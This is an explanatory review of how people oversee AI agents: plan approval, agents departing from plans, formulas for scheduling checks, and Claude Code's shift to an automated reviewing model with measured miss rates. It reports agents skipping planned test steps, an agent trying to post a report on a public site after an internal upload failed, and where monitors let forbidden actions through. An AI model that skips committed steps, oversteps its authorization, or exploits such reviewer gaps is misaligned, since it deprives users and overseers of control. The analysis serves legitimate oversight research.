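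Waypoint shifted developers' attention towards tests and the software's behaviour, but reviewing and revising took an average of 18 minutes instead of 8. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, though they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. A quiz that short could have missed a real improvement in understanding.

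Felder and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten software practitioners, recruited through their own professional networks. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. That is a reasonable way to save time if the inspection happens, but another practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the main points in the plan. Someone with both habits would not thoroughly check either the plan or the code.

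Rejection rates also vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, which requires engineers to approve a plan before coding starts. Its users approved 82% of the plans it generated.

The 39% figure is good evidence that users don't accept plans automatically, since most people need some opinion of a plan to send it back, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. People in He and colleagues' experiment readily changed plans, but they made more of them worse than better. A better test would be to put a known flaw in a plan, as Anthropic did with permission prompts in its study of paid testers.

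### Whether the agent follows the plan

Reading a plan carefully helps less if the agent then doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap".

Felder and colleagues let the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without further help, then traced the requests that developers had succeeded in adding to the plans. With the built-in modes, the agents fulfilled 11 of 18 such requests. Six of the seven failures concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One accepted plan ended with a step to compare the result against every requirement, but the agent skipped it. In another case, a developer wanted a single new module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent built the module but used it in only one place and wrote the rest of the changes separately across 34 files.

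With Waypoint, the agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests. Waypoint turns commitments into a checklist and instructs the agent to record evidence for each item it can check, which may explain the better result. The comparison is rough because developers made different requests in the two conditions.

All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including one for which the agent had done the server work but left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Permission prompts wouldn't have exposed the omission either, because they appear only when an agent tries to do something.

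Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plan-following on a much larger scale in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs. The plans were part of the agent's standing instructions, and no user had approved them. The usual plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix.

The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that occurred in the right order, and a fraction that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has completed two of four planned phases, so it scores the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63.

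The models often followed habits from their training instead of the plan. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easier bugs and kept closer to the plan on harder ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put that test after the fix, Devstral-small still wrote it first. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and repeating the plan every five steps improved their results. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan influences a model less as error messages and file contents accumulate after it.

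Departing from a plan sometimes helped. Agents fixed certain bugs only when they had no plan, because with one they wrote a faulty test and kept trying to pass it. All four models are now dated, so newer agents may follow plans more often.

Plans strongly influence the choices they spell out. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave newer models customer-service tasks in which the agent could look up either of two pieces of information first. In the retail tasks, one model chose one option in 90.9% of runs when the plan prioritized it, and in 0.3% when the plan prioritized the other. Without a plan, the choice could depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a second experiment, reversing a list of a customer's orders cut how often the same model chose a particular order from 96.7% to zero.

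These runs ended soon after the choice, and the plan stayed in the model's input throughout, so they don't show how well an agent follows a plan over hours of work. They do suggest that Tomas should spell out in the plan any choice he cares about.

### What the plan leaves open

The first step of Tomas's plan puts the claim status "behind existing auth", meaning the portal's existing login. He expects customers to see their own claims, but the agent could follow the plan as written with code that checks that a customer is logged in but not that the claim is theirs. Any customer could then read a stranger's claim by changing a number in the web address. The planned tests would still pass, because they cover only the four states of a claim.

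Some vagueness is unavoidable, because one step can stand for several actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reports that a small model's plans for tasks on websites averaged 5.5 steps and took about 12 actions to carry out. Adding detail doesn't fully solve the problem, since a very specific plan may rest on false assumptions about a website.

When that happens, the agent has to change course, and products differ in how much of this they show the user. Magentic-UI asks the user to approve a revised plan. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can call its planner again after a surprise such as a failed test or a conflict between software packages. Claude Code leaves plan mode once the user accepts the plan, and Anthropic says that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If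 the claims system turns out to accept only five requests a second, Tomas may not learn how the agent handled that limit until he sees the finished code.

When a step fails, the agent's next attempt may be far from what the user had in mind. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated review stopped it. A plan with the step "share the report" would have covered both the internal upload and the public post.

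A revised plan may also be less like one a person would write. Aghzal and colleagues let their agents patch or replace a failed plan. Replanning improved the results, but the share of steps that matched nothing in a human-written plan rose from 29% to 35%.

When a result doesn't match what the user wanted, Cursor advises undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. Anthropic's lesson recommends saving the accepted plan with the code and updating it whenever the work departs from it. Anthropic also suggests having a separate agent compare the finished changes with the plan. This check looks the most useful for catching omissions, because it starts from the planned work. Whether saved plans lead to better software is still an open question, according to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026).

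### Plans for long research tasks

Deep-research products, which search many sources and write a report, can also show a plan before they start. The documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, gives an example with Google's deep-research agent. A user asks for research on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the agent proposes a plan. The user asks for more on how the chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history, then approves the plan, and the agent begins the research.

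Approving the plan in this case sets the subject of the research report but doesn't give the agent any new power to change the user's files. A bad plan mostly wastes time, and users are well placed to spot one because they know what they want to find out. But the plan can't show which sources the agent will find, which it will rely on, or what it will do if a figure is missing. When the price of a child's aquarium ticket was missing, Magentic-UI's agent guessed it. Tomas can ask for tests in his plan and run them afterwards, but someone checking a finished research report has to open its sources.

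## Calculating when an agent should stop for a check

A plan can't settle everything in advance, so some checks have to happen while the agent works. Checking every step is tedious, but checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the task. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best times to check in between.

### Act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for a single decision about whether an agent should act, ask the user or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

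Each option has two possible outcomes, and the designer or the user gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of asking is 0.9*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*). The system calculates the expected values of acting and doing nothing the same way, then picks the option with the highest value. With these numbers, it should do nothing when *p* is below 33%, ask between 33% and 88%, and act above 88%.

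The thresholds move when the values change. If the user is concentrating on something else, which lowers both values for asking by 0.2, asking is the best option only between 56% and 63%. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to open the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

The rule works less well for a chain of steps. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of being right, and the agent applies the same thresholds to one step at a time. Every step clears the 88% threshold, so the agent never asks, but it will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. An early mistake can also ruin all the work that follows. The value of a check therefore depends on how much the agent has done since the last one and how much it would have to redo.

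### How people look for an agent's mistake

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended this kind of calculation to whole tasks. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. After a practice task, the participants checked the work only when the agent had finished, and seven of the eight disliked this. Participants didn't want to check everything either. One said of that option, "I'd rather do it myself".

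Most of them dealt with errors in the same way:

1. *Confirm.* They compared the current screen with the list of the agent's actions and decided whether all was well.
2. *Diagnose.* If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error.
3. *Correct.* They told the agent what it had done wrong.
4. *Redo.* The agent repeated the faulty step and everything after it.

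With checks during the task, diagnosis of an error can start from the last step the user verified, which leaves less to search and redo.

### The formula for expected time

The model finds the set of checks that minimizes the expected time to finish the task correctly. One check always comes at the end. The version below uses the same times for every step, while the paper allows them to vary.

- *N* is the number of steps, and *p*(*k*) is the probability that the agent gets step *k* right if everything before it is right.
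- *i* is the last step the user has verified, and *j* is the step after which the next check comes.
- *c* is the time to confirm, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to explain a correction, and *r* the time for the agent to redo one step.
- *P* is the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right, which is the product of their individual probabilities.
- *F*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one: the product of the probabilities for steps *i* + 1 to *m* − 1, times 1 − *p*(*m*).
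- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time to finish if the next check comes after step *j*, and *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) for any choice of *j*.

The formula is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where Σ adds up the terms for every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

The user always spends *c* on the check. With probability *P* they find nothing wrong, and the expected time left is *V*(*j*). Otherwise, some step *m* was the first to go wrong. The user inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the error, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The user has now verified only the steps before *m*, so the expected time left is *V*(*m* − 1).

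*V* appears on both sides of the formula, so dynamic programming solves it backwards from the end of the task, where *V*(*N*) is zero because nothing is left to do. It finds the best schedule for the last step, uses that to find the best schedule for the last two, and so on back to the start. At each stage it tries every position for the next check and stores the best one. The correction time *f* can be left out because someone has to correct every error whatever the schedule.

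### A task with five steps

In the paper's worked example, the agent's five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so it gets all five right about 32% of the time. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If only step 5 is left, checking it takes the user one unit. There is a 15% chance that the step is wrong, in which case diagnosing it takes one unit and redoing it takes another, and the user is then back where they started. So *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), which gives 1.53.

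With steps 4 and 5 left, checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 2.96, while leaving both to the final check gives 2.39. Working back to the start with the formula gives the times below. The best choice in each row is in bold.

| Steps verified so far | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
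| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 1–2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 1–3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 1–4 | | | | | **1.53** |

In the first row, the first check comes after step 2. If the user finds nothing wrong, the third row applies, and the next check comes after step 5. If they find that step 2 is wrong, they have verified only step 1, so the second row applies and the next check comes after step 3.

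This schedule takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

The checks are further apart later on because the agent is more reliable in the later steps. It gets both of the first two steps right 49% of the time and all of the last three right 65% of the time, so the later stretch is less likely to contain an error even though it is longer. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of a 16-step image-editing task. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable, the model scheduled checks closer together there. When every step had a success probability of 70% or less, it scheduled a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it scheduled only the check at the end.

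### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. They simulated the agent so they could control its speed and mistakes. Its tasks were filling a shopping cart (8 steps, each with an assumed success rate of 87.5%), editing an image (12 steps, 91%) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps, 93%).

The 48 participants did each kind of task twice, once with each schedule. The paired tasks had different content but an error in the same place. Each participant also did one task that had no error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

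| | Time saved by the model's schedule |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 15.64% |
| All tasks | 13.54% |

Overall, the average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds. Participants spent more time on confirmation but less on diagnosis, and the agent had less to redo. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred to check only at the end and two had no preference.

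Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The 13.54% saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in the timed comparison contained an error. At the assumed success rates, the agent would complete about a third of its tasks without an error, and intermediate checks can only slow those tasks down. Current agents are also more reliable on short tasks like these than the agents the success rates came from, so the model would now schedule fewer checks.

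Checking only at the end is also an easy baseline to beat. Zhou and colleagues chose it because they considered it the norm for agents, but participants never tried checking every step or approving a plan first. The researchers did simulate schedules with randomly placed checks, with 5,000 runs for each. Times were long with very few or very many checks and shortest in between. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. Choosing roughly the right number of checks therefore seems to matter more than placing them perfectly.

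### If the user misses the error

The formula assumes that a check always reveals an error. But people missed a real error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, even though researchers were watching and had asked them to think aloud.

A missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check. Once the user has confirmed the first two steps, they count as correct in the model, and any later diagnosis starts from step 3. If the mistake was in step 1, the user will search the wrong part of the task and may have the agent redo steps that were fine.

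Experiments with security warnings have shown that people also pay less attention as prompts repeat. Suppose a user catches 90% of errors at the first check and ten percentage points fewer at each one after that. In the five-step example, the user can catch a mistake in step 5 only at the final check. If they have checked every step, this is their fifth check and they catch the mistake 50% of the time. With the two-check schedule, it is their second and they catch it 80% of the time. The formula doesn't account for the way each extra check makes later ones less effective. A schedule that did would use fewer checks and save them for the steps that matter most.

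Measuring users' behaviour could make the problem worse. In the model, shorter confirmation times lead to more checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest eventually adjusting these times to each user, but someone who has stopped reading confirms very quickly, so a scheduler using their measured times would add more checks.

The difficulty remains even when agents make fewer errors. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a rule for evenly spaced checks when the agent redoes the whole stretch after an error. The best gap, in steps, is the square root of the product of the resources a check uses, measured in steps, and the average number of steps between errors. If a check uses as many resources as four steps and an error occurs every 100 steps, the best gap is 20 steps. If an error occurs every 10,000 steps, it is 200. Errors become 100 times rarer but checks only ten times rarer, so the share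 of checks with an error to find drops from about one in five to one in fifty. Users would then probably miss a larger share of the errors because of the low-prevalence effect.

In the model, each step is also either right or wrong, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. That suits a missing item in a shopping cart, but Lena might accept a hotel 14 kilometres from the venue if it were cheap enough. And a wrong hotel wouldn't spoil her flight, so the agent might not need to redo every later step.

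### If the agent can't undo the error

The formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can always go back and redo a step. Payments and emails need a check beforehand, because a later check "records consent too late" (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

Under the model, the agent would also tend to skip these checks if it was good at the action. Suppose the agent books the right hotel 99% of the time, and the booking costs €390 and is non-refundable. Mistakes then lose an average of €3.90 per booking. A ten-second check that catches only half of them still saves Lena €1.95 on average, which is well worth the time. Zhou and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest including money and other harms in the penalty for an error, or requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

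When even more is at stake, an imperfect check may not be enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows this for an agent that can verify a stored fact before acting on it, but the argument also applies to human approval. Suppose that 1% of bookings are still wrong after Lena has approved them, and that making a booking herself takes €20 worth of her time. If a mistake would cost more than €2,000, the expected loss after approval is more than €20. She should then make the booking herself whatever the check shows, so there is no point in checking.

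Interrupting the user also has drawbacks. *LHAW* (2026), which studies agents given incomplete instructions, lists the mental effort of switching tasks, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. Participants in the 48-person study wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were easy, such as shopping, although the agent often failed at those. Users may therefore find checks excessive even when their frequency is based on the agent's real error rates.

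When one person runs several agents, each agent's question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that lack some information and share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search for the information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. Wang and colleagues also proved that the best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting tasks together, so no method that ranks each agent separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their scheduling method cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

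### Learning when a user steps in

An agent can try to learn when its user would want a check instead of calculating when one is worthwhile. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset called CowCorpus, which collects examples of people stepping in. It records 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could pause it or take over at any time.

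Users stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent past obstacles such as complicated menus, and to express preferences. Some preferences occurred to them only as they watched. For example, people who asked for toothpaste might not name a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A confirmation prompt can bring out such preferences, but a formula based on error rates doesn't account for them.

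Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups. *Hands-off* users rarely stepped in, and *hands-on* users did so often. *Collaborative* users made brief corrections and gave control back to the agent, while *takeover* users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance and studied only 20 people, so the groups are best treated as descriptions of these users, not as established types.

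They then trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. The test set had 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The counts below are calculated from the rates reported in the paper.

| Predictor | Times it would ask | Interventions predicted (of 37) | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Always asks | 251 | 37 | 14.7% |
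| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason | 95 | 21 | 64.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 | 85.3% |

The trained model scored best on most of the paper's measures, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions and judged no more steps correctly than a system that never stops for a check. Half of its stops were correct, compared with the 15% expected from stopping at random. The paper's headline 61.4% improvement in accuracy is relative to the same model before training, which would have stopped at nearly every step.

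Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working agent that asked only when the user seemed likely to step in. Sixteen people tried it, including four who had contributed to CowCorpus. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the original agent's ratings from the first study, but most people in the comparison had used only one of the two agents. Since the predictions missed most interventions, users may simply have liked being interrupted less. Comparing the agent with one that asked just as rarely but at random would help show whether the timing of the questions mattered.

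A more basic limitation is that training on users' behaviour teaches a model when people step in, not when they should. If a user overlooks an error, the data records that step as one where the agent was right to continue. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of the training data because it contained no interventions. A model trained only on those users would learn never to ask, whether the users were satisfied with the agent's work or weren't looking.

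## Claude Code's permission prompts and the move to automated review

Claude Code originally followed the simplest rule for when an agent should stop, by asking the user for permission before each file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). By November 2026, new sessions started with a second language model reviewing the riskier actions instead of the user.

### From option to default in eight months

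Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review in March 2026 as a research preview for business teams. It described auto mode as a middle path between approving every action and turning the checks off, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for large enterprises and for developers who pay by usage. By November that had changed, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, whose users are often not programmers.

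Some sessions still start with manual approval, including unattended runs and those of organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies anything that needs approval unless a rule allows it in advance. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it. Anyone working manually may also see a third answer on a command's prompt, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and removes most later prompts.

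### How users were already avoiding prompts

Many users had stopped reviewing every command long before August. Some wrote allow rules, which let a type of command run without a prompt from then on. Tomas, the insurance engineer, might allow the command that runs his tests. If he instead allows every Python program, he has allowed almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

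By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules about as broad as the Python one, but doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. If they are shares of users with rules, about a quarter of all users wrote such a rule.

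Users could also bypass permissions altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, though clicking "don't ask again" can turn off far fewer prompts than a full bypass.

A sandbox, like the one in Magentic-UI, is a safer way to reduce prompts, since Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking. But Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Tomas could run his tests in a sandbox but couldn't release the claims page from it.

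In a quarter of sessions, then, automated review was introduced where there had been no review. It is harder to tell whether automated review is also better than a person answering prompts.

### How the reviewing model decides

In auto mode, a proposed action goes one of three ways:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that a narrow allow rule covers. Claude Code sets aside very broad rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
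2. Edits to most files in the project folder also run at once, on the grounds that the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. The reviewing model checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again, reasoning about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. In a session with 200 harmless actions, that would mean about one needless block instead of 17. The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate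 for the two stages together could be roughly 9% to 30%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job 123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

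More than twenty default rules list actions to block, such as irreversibly destroying data, sending internal data outside the company, or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The reviewer then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as permission. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

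When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The session continues, so a mistaken block usually means only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

A prompt that follows three blocked actions gives the user more information than an ordinary permission prompt because, like a browser's malware warning, it appears after an automated check has found a problem. But Tomas may have been away for an hour, and he has to judge the next command without having followed the work that led to it. Anthropic's articles don't report how well people answer these prompts.

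### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate it reported in August as a sign that many users were clicking through permission prompts by reflex. They may well have been, but the approval rate can't distinguish reflexive approvals from considered ones.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. Someone who approves every prompt without looking has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points higher.

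If users approve 97% of prompts and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, they reject 30 commands per 1,000, at least 29 of them harmless. Users may have rejected the harmless ones because they wanted a different approach or had changed their minds. The approval rate would be the same whether they rejected the dangerous command or approved it. A 97% approval rate is evidence of carelessness only if more than 3% of the prompts should have been rejected.

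The figure had been 93% in March. The rise could mean that users were paying less attention, that the agent was proposing better commands, or that different people were answering the prompts.

### The planted command

Anthropic also ran a test to measure attention to permission prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

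The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
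| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows what a person would add by reviewing every command after the automated check. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too, so adding a second review helps less than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated.

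In ordinary use, people might do even worse as a second line of defence. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and auto mode removes 89% of the dangerous ones, about one in 9,000 of the remaining commands is dangerous. Tomas would have to read thousands of harmless prompts for each dangerous one, and people search less thoroughly when targets are that rare.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, although the article doesn't say whether the timing of the planted command was randomized. If it wasn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers.

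The testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands even before a long run of prompts. Fatigue lowered that rate further, but it can't explain most of the misses.

### What the test leaves uncertain

With 1,053 people, the sampling error is small, about plus or minus two percentage points, so the main doubts are about the set-up. The testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file disappeared. They may also have assumed that a research company's test environment was safe, as many participants in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings did. Tomas would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete his company's claims.

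Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether everyone has a 13.6% chance of noticing one or a careful minority notices nearly all of them. The difference matters to a company choosing who should approve its software releases.

Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, they approved 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of unsafe ones. That difference of about 11 points would mean they told the two apart poorly, but better than if they hadn't looked at all.

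The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and recognizing such commands requires no private knowledge of what the user wants, which favours a model over a person. Anthropic both sells the product and chose the test. Ordinary prompts still look far from effective, but the 75-point difference does not measure how much safer a careful engineer would be in auto mode.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still let through the other 11%. He worries more about hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permissions bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

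### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

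These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include six harmful ones. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%.

Users also chose their own mode at that time, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes work by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have involved live databases more often. Serious harm did occur in sessions where people were approving the actions, but the comparison can't show how much of it auto mode would have prevented.

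### When the user doesn't state the limits

Automated review does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 maintenance requests such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Each request has a clear goal but is deliberately vague about how far the agent may go. An answer key defines which items the agent may change.

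Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that the answer key ruled out. One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer approved 70.3% of the forbidden ones and 68.1% of the permitted ones, much as if it had decided at random.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 54% of the forbidden actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The team then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence added to it stating the limits. The table shows the results of this second round, with approvals of permitted actions calculated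 from the share blocked.

| | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Permitted actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 58% | 8% | 98% |
| Codex | 92% | 90% | 20–26% | 97% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 71% | 20% | 98% |

With the original requests, none of the products reliably distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three rounds.

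Most of the errors occurred because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Suppose Tomas types "delete the old branches for the claims page" and means only his own. Nothing in his request rules out deleting a colleague's branch.

These miss rates can't fairly be compared directly with the 11% from the planted commands, since the reviewer lacked the rule it was supposed to apply. But the results still count against auto mode by Anthropic's own standard. In its March article, Anthropic says the reviewer should block a mass deletion when the request is as vague as "clean up old branches", because the user may have meant something narrower.

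Giving Claude Code's review to a more capable model didn't solve the problem. In Yang and colleagues' test, the stronger model reduced the number of missed forbidden actions from ten to one out of 24 by refusing to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also needlessly blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in other tasks, up from 23.

Seeing the results of earlier tool calls also helped reviewers who knew the limits. In a separate comparison across several models, these reviewers approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations without the results and 4% with them. Anthropic had found that its own reviewer did better without the agent's messages and tool results, but it tested a different set of actions and removed both kinds of text together.

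In this benchmark, the most useful thing a person could do was state the limits before the agent started. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Claude Code finished with the correct result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Tomas could therefore get more benefit from telling the agent "only branches that I created" than from a prompt before each deletion.

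This is a best case, because the researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key. A real user may not think of every limit or may state one wrongly. AmPermBench also doesn't include human reviewers for comparison. Tomas knows whose branches he meant, but he could still miss a colleague's branch in a list of twenty.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

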